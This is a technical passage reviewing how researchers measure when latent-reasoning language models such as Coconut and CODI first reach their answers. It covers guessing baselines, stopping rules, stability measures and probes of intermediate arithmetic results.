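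$$S_{\mathrm{guess}}(k) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

CommonsenseQA has five options, and Li and colleagues stop at six steps. Random guessing at each step would then give a cumulative solved fraction of 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74. On yes-or-no questions, the fraction would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.98.

| Independent guesses | *k* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
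| Two options | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Accuracy at each single step would stay at 0.2 or 0.5. The guessing curves climb quickly and then level off, which is also how Li and colleagues describe their measured curves on CommonsenseQA. We can't tell from the shape alone whether a model solved most of the questions early or kept changing its guess.

However, a model's successive answers are unlikely to be independent, since every stop shares the same question and the same earlier steps. If a model guesses once and repeats the guess at every stop, S(*k*) stays at 0.2 for five options and 0.5 for two. For cases in between, suppose that at each new stop the model keeps its previous answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks afresh from all the options. A model that has not yet hit the right option then hits it at the next stop with probability (1 − *r*)/*m*, so

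$$S_{\mathrm{guess}}(k) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1-r}{m}\right)^{k-1}$$

If a model that is guessing keeps its previous answer half of the time and otherwise guesses again at random, the expected cumulative solved fraction after six stops is 0.53 with five options and 0.88 with two. If it keeps its answer 90% of the time, the fractions are 0.28 and 0.61. Guesses can also repeat less often than independent ones would. A model that tried a different option at each stop would reach the correct one by the fifth stop on every five-option question.

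Real models presumably get some questions right reliably and guess on others. Suppose a model gives the right answer at every step on half of the five-option questions and guesses independently at each step on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 at every step, but S(6) is 0.87. A reader who saw only the cumulative curve might conclude that latent steps two to six had solved another quarter of the test set.

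Lucky guesses are less of a problem in arithmetic, because a number picked at random would almost never be right. But a model that stops too soon may return a number from the question or a partial result, which is occasionally also the correct answer.

### Baselines and error bars

A shuffled-answer baseline estimates how much luck contributes to S(*k*) without assuming how a model guesses. The researcher keeps each row of decoded answers intact but pairs it with the gold answer to a different problem, recomputes S(*k*), and averages the result over many shuffles. The shuffled curve stays near 0.2 if the model repeats one option at all six stops, and rises if the model switches among options. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters A to E, the baseline at step *k* is roughly the average number of different letters decoded so far, divided by five. Six independent guesses produce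 3.69 different letters on average, which gives 0.74 again.

In the worked example, the shuffled curve is zero at every step because no gold answer appears in another problem's row. This rules out a general bias towards common numbers, but not coincidences within a problem, such as a partial result that equals the answer, since shuffling breaks the link between a problem's numbers and its gold answer.

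Subtracting the baseline from S(*k*) also doesn't give the share of problems that a model reliably solves. For the model that reliably answers half of the five-option questions, S(6) is 0.87 and the shuffled value is 0.47, so the difference is 0.40 rather than 0.50. Comparing S(*k*) with the baseline shows whether the decoded answers carry information about the correct ones, but per-step accuracy is a better guide to how much information they carry.

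*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) excludes all of an experiment's numbers from its main claim if the shuffle control fails. This happened in an experiment where a trained reader tried to recover a reasoning model's final letter early, as the model answered four-option questions. The same rule would suit curves of S(*k*), so a real curve would not count as evidence of early solving where the shuffled curve comes close to it.

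The curve also needs a reading at step zero. Li and colleagues' minimum starts at step 1, so a problem that the model could answer straight from the question has a first correct step of 1, and the first latent step appears to have solved it. Suppose that in the worked example the model already gives 12 and 7 before any reasoning. Then S(0) is 0.4, and step 1 adds nothing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe test budgets from zero to six latent steps, and the reading at zero matters in their results because their models rarely need any latent steps on logic puzzles. This reading adds one more chance to guess, which raises the independent-guessing value for five options from 0.74 to 0.79, so the shuffled baseline should include it too.

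Error bars depend first on the number of problems. With the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, a share near one half has a 95% margin of about ±2.7 percentage points. With only the five problems above, the 95% Wilson interval around 0.8 runs from 0.38 to 0.96. The Wilson interval is a standard method for shares that remains sensible in small samples. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026), a study of padding in written reasoning, uses it for the shares it reports.

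Neighbouring points on one curve come from the same problems, so their errors are correlated. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026), a method for teaching models when to stop reasoning, deals with a similar difficulty by resampling whole problems. For S(*k*), this would mean drawing *N* problems at random with replacement, keeping each problem's row of answers together, recomputing the whole curve, and repeating this thousands of times (*Settle* uses 20,000 draws). The resulting interval covers uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but not variation from retraining the model.

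However, resampling can't establish that a late step helps. S(6) − S(5) is never negative in any sample, so its interval will usually lie above zero if even a few problems are first solved at step 6. Showing that the step helps requires comparing the rise with the rise in the shuffled curve, or with the change in accuracy, which can be negative.

### Why a stopping rule can't reach S(*k*)

S(*k*) is the accuracy of a procedure that goes through the answers decoded up to step *k* in order and stops at the first one that matches the key. Nobody could use this procedure on a new problem, because it requires the correct answer. A usable rule has to decide when to stop from only the question and what the model has produced so far. S(*k*) is an upper limit on the accuracy of any such rule that always stops by step *k* and returns the answer decoded at the step where it stops.

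A stopping rule can fall well short of the limit. One natural rule stops as soon as two successive answers agree. On the five problems it returns 12, 30, 9, 60 and 3, for an accuracy of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for S(4) and 0.6 for the full run. It uses 2.8 steps on average. Stopping every problem after step 2 would use fewer steps and reach an accuracy of 0.6.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give a real case in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* where the same rule would fail. They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its forced answers were 99 at 0 and 128 tokens, 112 at 256, 119 at 384, and 109 at 512, 768 and 1,024. The first correct stop is at 512 tokens, but a rule that waited for two matching answers would have stopped at 128 and returned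 99, Allen's current age.

Dong and colleagues judge a stopping rule by its lost-correct risk, *R*. This is the share of all questions that the full run gets right and the rule gets wrong. A rule can also gain questions, when it stops on a right answer that the model would later have dropped. If *G* is the share gained, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rule}} = R - G \le R$$

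Stopping after step 2 in the worked example loses the problem with gold answer 7 and gains the one with gold answer 45, so accuracy stays at 0.6 even though one problem in five is lost. S(*k*) does not include such losses, because it counts the problem with gold answer 7 as solved from step 1 onwards.

A rule that works without the answer key may recover little of the gap between the ever-pass rate and final accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that their diffusion models' ever-pass rate on GSM8K was 12 percentage points above final accuracy. They let the answers from all the steps vote, with later steps counting for more. This voting doesn't use the answer key, and it improved accuracy by an average of 1.5% across their test sets.

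### Other ways to mark the step

Several studies use a different reference answer or require the answer to persist across later steps. In the table, *a*ₖ is the answer decoded at step *k*, *a*\* is the gold answer, *a*_T is the answer after the full run, and *p*ₖ is the model's confidence in its answer at step *k*.

| Measure | Formula | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| First correct step | $\min\{k : a_k = a^*\}$ | Gold |
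| First match | $\min\{k : a_k = a_T\}$ | Model's own |
| Stable match | $\min\{k : a_j = a_T \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$ | Model's own |
| Commitment point | $\min\{k : a_k = a^*\}$, for written steps | Gold |
| Commitment boundary | $\arg\max_k\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$ | None |
| Prediction depth | $\min\{l : a_j = a_T \text{ for all } j \ge l\}$, for layers | Model's own |

First match and stable match come from Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Applied to the five problems, they give:

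| Gold answer | Full-run answer | First correct step | First match | Stable match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 45 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | ∞ | 4 | 4 |

When the full run ends on the right answer, the first match is the same as the first correct step. The two differ on the problems with gold answers 45 and 8, where the model ends on a wrong answer. Every problem has a first match and a stable match because the full-run answer matches itself. The averages here are 2.2 steps for the first match and 2.8 for the stable match, while the average first correct step is infinite. A cumulative curve of matches also always reaches 100% at the last step, even for a model that gets every problem wrong, so it shows when answers settle but not whether they are right.

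Chance affects the two match measures very differently. Suppose a model guesses at random on true-or-false questions, independently at each budget from zero to six steps. At least one of the six shorter budgets matches the full run 98% of the time, but all six match it only 1.6% of the time. Independent guesses therefore rarely produce an early stable match. But a model that always answers "true" has a stable match at step zero on every question, so the measure still needs an accuracy check.

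Brown and colleagues define stability with a product. If *E* is 1 when two answers are mathematically equivalent and 0 otherwise, stop *j* out of *K* is stable when

$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T)$$

equals 1, and a single mismatch at or after *j* makes it 0. They illustrate it with a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. The model's forced answer was 107 after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, and later returned to 107. It was stable only from 1,573 tokens. The product also makes the measure sensitive to grading errors. Brown and colleagues' checker counts a failed comparison as a mismatch, so one badly formatted answer late in a run would delay the stable match even if the model's answer had not changed.

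Whether an answer is compared with the gold answer or the model's own final answer can matter less than whether we look for the first match or a stable one. Brown and colleagues labelled 40,000 stopping points for stability, once against each of these two answers, and the labels differed at only 689 points. This result comes from one model on mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, and the labels would differ more often for a model that often settled on wrong answers.

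The number of stops matters too. Adding a stop between two existing ones can only raise S at later points, because it gives the model another chance to be right, and can only lower the share of answers that count as stable at earlier points, because a new answer may disagree. A study with six stops is therefore not directly comparable on either measure to one with forty, the most that Brown and colleagues allow in one run.

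Stable match has a precedent in image recognition. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs before its classification of an image is effectively fixed. At various layers, they compared the image's hidden state with those of the training images and took the most common class among the 30 nearest. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final classification. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true class instead, but this would have required a second rule for images that the network gets wrong. Li and colleagues' definition handles the same problem by assigning infinity.

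Baldock and colleagues also had to choose a readout. A linear probe using logistic regression could already separate all the training images after the first convolution, so it would have put nearly all their predictions at the start of the network. The nearest-neighbour method became accurate more gradually.

Parekh and Goyal's commitment point is the first correct step applied to written reasoning, with forced answering after each step. They treat every later step as "performative", meaning that it continues after the answer was available. For a chain of *T* steps with commitment point *c*, the performative share is

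$$\frac{T - c}{\max(T - 1,\, 1)}$$

On the problem whose gold answer is 45, *c* is 2 and the share is 2/3. Yet those two later steps changed the answer from 45 to 60, so they had an effect, though a harmful one. The problem whose gold answer is 8 has no commitment point, and Parekh and Goyal assign such chains a share of zero. This makes the average over the five problems 0.67, compared with 0.83 without the unsolved problem. A model could therefore lower its average by failing more often. Parekh and Goyal note that a zero of this kind does not mean the reasoning is faithful.

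*TRACES* (2026) avoids unsolved problems by analysing only samples that the model gets right. It uses the first step at which the model's text expresses the correct answer. In the worked example, this would keep the problems with gold answers 12, 30 and 7, and S(*k*) would become 0.67, 1, 1 and 1. It would exclude the problem with gold answer 45, so the data would no longer show that the model sometimes abandons right answers.

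In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) force an answer after every sentence and record the model's confidence, which is the probability of its top choice. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most. Suppose that on the problem with gold answer 45, confidence is 0.2 before any reasoning and then 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The largest rise is at step 3, where the forced answer becomes 60. If confidence at step 2 were 0.7 instead, the boundary would move to step 2, where the forced answer is still 45.

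The formula does not compare answers, so Scalena and colleagues do that separately. They set a threshold, 0.55 here, halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full run. A step has no guess if its confidence is below the threshold; above it, the step has a "final-guess" if its answer matches the full-run answer and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. In the second version of the example, the 45 at step 2 is a mid-guess. Every run also has a largest rise, even if confidence increases evenly, so the boundary is informative only if that rise stands out from the others.

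Scalena and colleagues exclude problems the model already gets right without reasoning and those where reasoning adds less than 0.5 to its confidence in the correct answer. If the model in the worked example gave 12 and 7 at step zero, they would exclude both problems. The boundary therefore marks the decisive sentence only in problems where reasoning mattered, and a researcher would need S(0) to find out how many there are.

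## Experiments that stop latent reasoning early

Li and colleagues ran their early-stopping experiment on Coconut and CODI versions of three language models: GPT-2, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every version used six latent steps, and they plotted S(*k*) for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

### Commonsense questions and arithmetic

On CommonsenseQA, S(*k*) typically rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it more often kept growing, in several cases until step six. Stronger models tended to start higher and level off sooner. Whether a model used Coconut or CODI was a poor predictor of its curve's shape. Li and colleagues publish the curves as graphs without printed values, so we can compare their shapes but not exact shares.

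The curves have no measurement at step zero, so the quick rise on CommonsenseQA doesn't show that the first latent steps contributed much to accuracy. The curves may include questions that a model could answer without latent reasoning, and guessing may account for part of the rise.

Both problems are smaller in arithmetic, because lucky guesses are rare and small models can solve few GSM8K problems immediately. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 to answer immediately, it got 16.8% of the problems right. The late growth on GSM8K is therefore better evidence that latent steps contribute, although S(*k*) also counts right answers that the model later drops.

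Li and colleagues say they decode the answer directly from the latent vector at the stopping point, but they don't specify what text comes just before the answer in this experiment. In their other measurements, this text matches each design's training format, which is three hash signs for Coconut and "The answer is" for CODI. If the early stops use the same formats, the model may do some of the arithmetic after the stop, while it processes this text.

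### Overwriting one latent step

To find out which steps the final answer depended on, Li and colleagues replaced one latent vector at a time with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. Zeroing a single step changed roughly 10–20% or more of answers on GSM8K in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA. In several cases, the step with the largest effect was in the middle of the sequence. Coconut models generally changed their answers more often than CODI models, and stronger models changed theirs less often.

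This measure counts any change in the answer, even from one wrong answer to another, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the datasets. GPT-2 gets most GSM8K problems wrong with either design, and a slight disturbance can turn a wrong 71 into a wrong 72. CommonsenseQA has only five answer letters, so a similar disturbance will often leave the letter unchanged.

A vector of zeros is also unlike anything the model normally receives, so an answer may change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. Li and colleagues tried five other replacements, such as the average vector for that step or the original vector with random noise added. With these replacements, the pattern across steps stayed much the same on the CODI version of Llama.

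Zeroing one step leaves five others that may hold the same information. Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead replaced all the latent vectors at once, each with the average for its position. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 percentage points, depending on the model. CODI on GPT-2 fell the most, from 42.2% to about 11%. GPT-2 trained to answer immediately reached 16.8%, so a model that has learned to rely on its latent vectors can do worse when they are uninformative than a model that never had any.

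### How the effect of one step spreads

The effect of a latent step may pass to the answer through each of the later steps, or it may skip some of them. Li and colleagues investigated this by combining zeroing with early stopping. They zeroed step *t*, stopped at a later step *s*, and compared the model's probabilities there with those from an undisturbed run stopped at the same place. They fed in the correct answer token by token instead of letting the model generate its own, a procedure called teacher forcing, so that both runs predicted the same tokens. For an answer of *L* tokens, the influence of step *t* at step *s* is

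$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{u=1}^{L} D_{KL}\left(p_u^{(s)}\,\|\,\tilde{p}_u^{(s)}\right)\right]$$

Here *p* is the undisturbed probability distribution for the answer's *u*-th token, *p̃* is the distribution after zeroing, and the average is over problems.

Suppose that after step four on Carmen's problem, a model gives "70" a probability of 0.8 and "60" a probability of 0.2. If zeroing step two changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3), or about 0.33. A divergence of zero would mean zeroing step two left these probabilities unchanged.

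Six steps give 15 pairs of an earlier and a later step. Li and colleagues calculate the share of the total influence that falls on the five pairs of neighbouring steps. If all pairs had equal influence, this share would be 0.33. For models that wrote out their reasoning, it was at least 0.6 on GSM8K, so each written step mostly affected the next one. The share was markedly lower for the latent models, where much of the influence skipped intermediate steps and appeared at step five or six. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early step often went directly to the last step. CODI's pattern was less extreme.

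The two kinds of reasoning are not quite comparable here. A latent step is a single vector, whereas a written step usually has several tokens, and the experiment uses only the hidden state at the last one. Some of the skips also have a more direct explanation, which is that the answer tokens in a normal run can attend to every latent vector. Zeroing step two can therefore change the answer after step four without changing step three or four, so a large *W* for steps two and four does not prove that step two influenced step four.

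If the skips do reflect how the steps work together, early stops are harder to interpret. Stopping after step three could cut off a later step in which the model would have used something it stored in step one.

### Two readouts that disagreed

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model commits to one answer early or keeps several in play. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They sampled several runs for each question and kept only the questions on which some runs ended in "yes" and others in "no". At each latent step *t*, they then measured the support for the less likely answer:

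$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\mathrm{yes}}(t),\, p_{\mathrm{no}}(t)\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates.

With teacher forcing, the score was low from the first step and changed little, which suggests that the model settled on an answer early. The score was much higher throughout when measured with a probe, and it fell clearly only at the last step, so by this measure both answers remained possible until the end. CODI models had higher probe scores than Coconut models.

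The paper describes the probe in two ways, and how much weight its results deserve depends on which is right. The main text describes a procedure that turns the latent vector into next-token probabilities within a handwritten context. The appendix describes a linear classifier, trained separately for each step, that predicts which answer a run will reach. A linear classifier that could extract no useful information from the latent vectors would give each answer about 0.5 and so produce the highest possible score, even if the model had already settled on an answer in a form the classifier couldn't read.

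Standard Coconut and CODI models don't sample tokens during their latent steps, so repeated runs on one question should produce identical latent vectors unless the researchers add noise. If the runs differed only once the model began to write its answer, a probe of the earlier vectors could not have predicted which answer each run would give.

Li and colleagues conclude that we should distinguish between an answer being available, meaning early stopping can recover it, and being stable, meaning later computation no longer overturns it. In their account, a correct answer may be available at an intermediate step before later steps make it stable, which is why damage to a late step can still change an answer that was readable earlier.

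This account fits the researchers' results, but those are totals over whole test sets. When the researchers zeroed step five, the answers that changed may have come mostly from problems whose correct answer was not yet readable at step four. A more direct test would zero step five only on problems whose correct answer was first readable at step two, and count how many answers changed.

### Logic puzzles without latent steps

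Dilgren and Wiegreffe included a reading at zero steps, which the S(*k*) curves lack. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B to reason in latent steps, to write out their reasoning, or to answer immediately, with separate models for arithmetic and for the logic tasks PrOntoQA and ProsQA. For CODI on GPT-2 arithmetic, they instead used the version its designers released. They then ended the latent reasoning early. For the models that wrote out their reasoning, they removed complete written steps.

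The table gives the average stable match, the point from which the answer no longer changes, as a percentage of the full reasoning.

| Base model | Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
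| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic tasks, the latent models almost never needed a latent step. Coconut gave the same answer with no latent steps as with six on nearly every problem. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of their steps on the same tasks.

The latent models were also mostly right, scoring between 81.6% and 99.0% on the logic tasks. Replacing all the latent vectors with averages changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The latent steps didn't raise the models' confidence either, since the probability of the final answer averaged close to 1 at every stopping point.

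On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut on GPT-2 needed an average of 69% of its six steps, or about 4.1, before its answer stopped changing, while Coconut on Llama needed about 1.4. The share of steps needed varied widely between problems, with standard deviations of 32 to 36 percentage points. Coconut on GPT-2 first reached its final answer after 54.4% of the steps on average, so it sometimes left that answer and later returned to it.

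Coconut's answers on Llama settled early largely because the latent steps added little, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model solved arithmetic problems efficiently. It got 35.7% of them right, compared with 30.1% for a Llama model trained to answer immediately. Averaging its latent vectors lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points, about the same as that difference.

PrOntoQA has a shortcut that may explain why no latent steps were necessary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the category with the most onward links solves every problem in the dataset. A typical problem says that Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and asks whether he is wooden. Vumpuses lead to two further categories and lorpuses to one, so vumpus is the right choice. Categories with more links also appear more often in the text, so a model could find the path by counting words instead of following rules.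 Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that their models do this.

### What the training contributed

If the latent steps are unnecessary on the logic tasks, something else must explain the high scores. On ProsQA, GPT-2 scored 98.0% with Coconut but only 76.0% when trained to answer immediately. Coconut training also included worked solutions, which the other model's training did not, and more passes over the data.

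To separate the effect of the latent steps from the effect of training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, write out their reasoning, or use latent steps. Special tokens after the question selected the mode. A model's three modes shared the same weights and training data. The table shows how many percentage points the latent mode gained over the immediate one.

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
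|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

On the logic tasks, the advantage of latent steps almost disappeared. The three-mode Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 94.2% on ProsQA with or without latent steps, and 88.2% when it wrote out its reasoning. The model trained only to answer immediately scored 76.0%, so learning from worked solutions had evidently improved the three-mode model's immediate answers too.

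The arithmetic column is more surprising, because early stopping had shown that separately trained models needed their latent steps for arithmetic. In the three-mode version, only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from latent steps. One reason may be that learning three modes at once weakened the latent one. Coconut on GPT-2 got 33.1% of arithmetic problems right when trained by itself but 22.1% in the latent mode of the combined model. Results also vary between training runs. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised this kind of comparison, had found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points.

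In arithmetic, written reasoning outperformed latent steps by 3.5 points (CODI on GPT-2) to 29.3 points (Coconut on Llama). Intermediate steps could therefore help the models on these problems, but latent steps helped much less than written ones.

### Does Coconut search in parallel?

The Coconut paper offers a more ambitious explanation for the method's success on ProsQA. A latent vector can give some weight to several categories, whereas a written step has to name one. The paper suggests that Coconut uses this to explore many paths at once, like a breadth-first search, which examines everything one link away before moving on to what is two links away. In the paper's analysis, the first latent vector spread its probability over a few candidate categories, and the second concentrated it on fewer.

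Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top-ranked category was already the model's final answer. They think the probabilities become more concentrated because the model becomes more confident in an answer it had from the start. The designers had also shown examples in which Coconut took some latent steps and then continued in writing, with probabilities that looked like a search tree. Dilgren and Wiegreffe respond that Coconut's training included such mixtures of latent and written steps. They expect that Coconut would have given the same answer without any search if the designers had made it answer immediately.

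The early-stopping result does not rule out search. The model might explore several paths within its layers while it processes the question, or it might search during the latent steps of a normal run even though it could answer without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge both possibilities.

There is better evidence for parallel search in models trained from scratch. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues worked out how a Coconut model could do it, with latent vector *i* as the average of the embeddings of everything reachable in *i* links. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on a version of ProsQA, and its latent vectors resembled reachable categories more than unreachable ones. The models in the early-stopping experiment started from pretrained GPT-2 and Llama. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the two kinds of training and found parallel search only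 in models trained from scratch. Coconut may therefore be able to learn parallel search but usually not learn it when it starts from an ordinary language model.

### Recovering worked solutions from latent vectors

Arithmetic was the only task on which the latent steps mattered, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked there for signs of what the steps contained. In one example, Carmen's puzzle problem, they applied the logit lens to the latent vectors of Coconut on GPT-2. The top token was "30" for the second vector, "40" for the fifth, and "70" for the last, just before the end marker.

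To check for this on a large scale, they wrote a program that searches for a complete worked solution among the top ten tokens at each position. It works backwards from the final answer, and the numbers used in a calculation have to appear before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the dataset's own solution for 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the program take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. On Carmen's problem, for example, it then no longer had to find the 10 and the 3 in the latent vectors.

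The other three models mostly stored results without the numbers that went into them. The program found a solution for 65–71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, and 8–17% when it couldn't. The 65–93% figures across the four models are therefore mainly evidence that the intermediate results were present in a sensible order.

Chance matches explain little of this. When the program searched for solutions to five unrelated problems, it found at least one only 2–8% of the time. Longer solutions were harder to recover. For Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

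The program also found a correct solution behind 24–36% of the wrong answers. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 had 60 among its top ten tokens but ranked 140 higher and answered 140, which would be correct if Bailey had lost $5 a week. A lens that accepted any of the top ten tokens would count this as an early correct answer.

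A second method, which needs no solution in advance, is to propose a calculation for the top number at each latent vector and test it by editing the question. In a problem about two friends' medals, the top number at one vector was 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 in the question to a 6, the number became 16, which matches 22 − 6 but not 6 + 22 − 10. They made three edits for every step. With Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed at least one test for 93% of correct answers, and all three tests for 67%. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. This experiment used 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each one token long.

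These results suggest why arithmetic answers often take several latent steps to become readable. If a model does not work out Carmen's 40 until the fifth vector, stopping after the second leaves both 5 × 8 and the final addition for the layers that run after the stop. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that neither method proves that the model uses the numbers it stores. They add that Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so other kinds of latent reasoning may be much harder to read.

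### Stopping at an unfamiliar length

A model stopped early may answer wrongly because it isn't used to that number of latent steps, rather than because it needed the missing ones. CODI always ran six latent steps in training. Coconut's training included shorter runs, but written steps usually came between them and the answer.

On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut was trained with two, four and six latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama version added one step at each training stage, so it was trained with every number of steps from one to six. If many of the failures come from using a number of steps absent from training, GPT-2's accuracy should dip after one, three and five steps, while Llama's should not. Such a dip would show in the accuracy at each separate step, but not in S(*k*).

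On the logic tasks, unfamiliar lengths did no harm. Neither design had been trained to answer immediately, with no latent steps, yet both gave nearly the same answers without them. A success at an unfamiliar length shows that the model needed neither the missing steps nor training at that length, but a failure could come from the lack of either. The three-mode models avoid this problem at step zero because they were trained to answer immediately, and their small gains on arithmetic suggest that early stopping may overstate how much the latent steps contribute.

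A forced-stop test on another kind of model shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned written solutions into images and compressed the images into short sequences of symbols from a learned vocabulary of 10,000. They then trained language models to produce these symbols instead of written reasoning. Each model's own output determines when it stops reasoning and answers. A model based on Qwen3-VL-4B, which can process both images and text, averaged 5.4 symbols and 63.2% accuracy across four sets of arithmetic problems.

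Forcing this model to stop after four symbols lowered its accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. With a limit of ten, accuracy was 60.5%, even though the average length fell only from 5.4 to 5.1. Chang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the arithmetic, which they think needs more than four latent steps to build up the intermediate quantities.

Another of their experiments suggests that the number of steps only partly explains the loss. A version trained on more tightly compressed solutions used 2.8 symbols on average and scored 5.6 points lower than the normal version, less than half the loss from the forced stop at four. The two losses are not directly comparable because Chang and colleagues measured this one before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. Even so, a model can evidently do fairly well with fewer than four symbols if it has been trained to.

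The 12.4-point loss could still have a cause other than unfamiliarity. Each symbol in the tightly compressed version stands for more of the solution, so 2.8 symbols can cover all of it, while four symbols from the normal model may cover only the beginning. The forced stop could then fail because the normal model had not finished working out the solution, even if it had no trouble switching to an answer at that point.

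How much a latent vector changes from step to step seems to only partly predict whether an early stop is safe. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that CODI's latent vectors converge over the steps, while Coconut's start out stable and then diverge. A CODI vector after four steps should therefore be closer to the one the model normally answers from. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stable matches fit this on GPT-2 arithmetic, where CODI's answers settled earlier than Coconut's. But on Llama CODI's answers settled later, and on the logic tasks Coconut needed fewer steps than CODI.

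An inserted end marker can also mislead by failing to stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning* that models that write out their thoughts do not always give a clean answer when the marker that normally ends the thinking is inserted. If a model goes on reasoning after the marker, a researcher may credit the answer to an earlier step than the one that produced it. This error is less likely with Coconut and CODI when they answer with a single number, although they too could write out further steps if nothing prevents it.

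To test whether Coconut and CODI fail when stopped early partly because the number of latent steps is unfamiliar, a researcher could keep all six latent positions but replace the last four vectors with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's average vectors. The model would then answer after its usual number of steps, but only the first two would be specific to the problem. If it did much better than when simply stopped at step two, the unfamiliar length would account for at least part of the failure.

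## Tests on problems with known intermediate results

Carmen's total of 70 depends on two earlier results, 30 and 40. If a model works through her problem, it should compute both of these before it computes 70. A researcher can search the hidden states for all three numbers and compare the point at which each first becomes readable. S(*k*) can't provide this check because it records only the final answer.

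If 70 becomes readable before 30 and 40, the model may have guessed or taken a shortcut, such as recalling a similar problem. It may also have computed 30 and 40 in a form that the readout doesn't detect.

The numbers can also appear in the expected order by chance. Three numbers can appear in six orders, and two of these fit Carmen's problem, since either 30 or 40 could come first. Numbers that appeared at random moments would therefore pass the test a third of the time. When each result in a problem requires the one before it, only one order fits. The best evidence comes from also changing an intermediate value inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match.

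### Two stored values in CODI

The study that introduced the comparison of immediate, written and latent answers also examined the latent vectors of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Its 20 question templates each required three calculations and were filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one example, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The calculations are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

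The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, and the same two positions held the intermediate values in the other prompts. Most of the remaining vectors gave low-probability tokens with no clear meaning. The final answer did not appear in any of them, which fits CODI's training on written solutions without their last step.

The researchers also stopped the model early. Accuracy rose sharply after the fifth latent step and did not improve after the sixth. The model could therefore often answer correctly once it had the second intermediate value, even though the lens did not show the answer in any latent vector. The simplest explanation is that the layers run after the stop did the last addition. If so, a first correct step of five on the team problem would mean that the model had computed 16 by that step, not 24.

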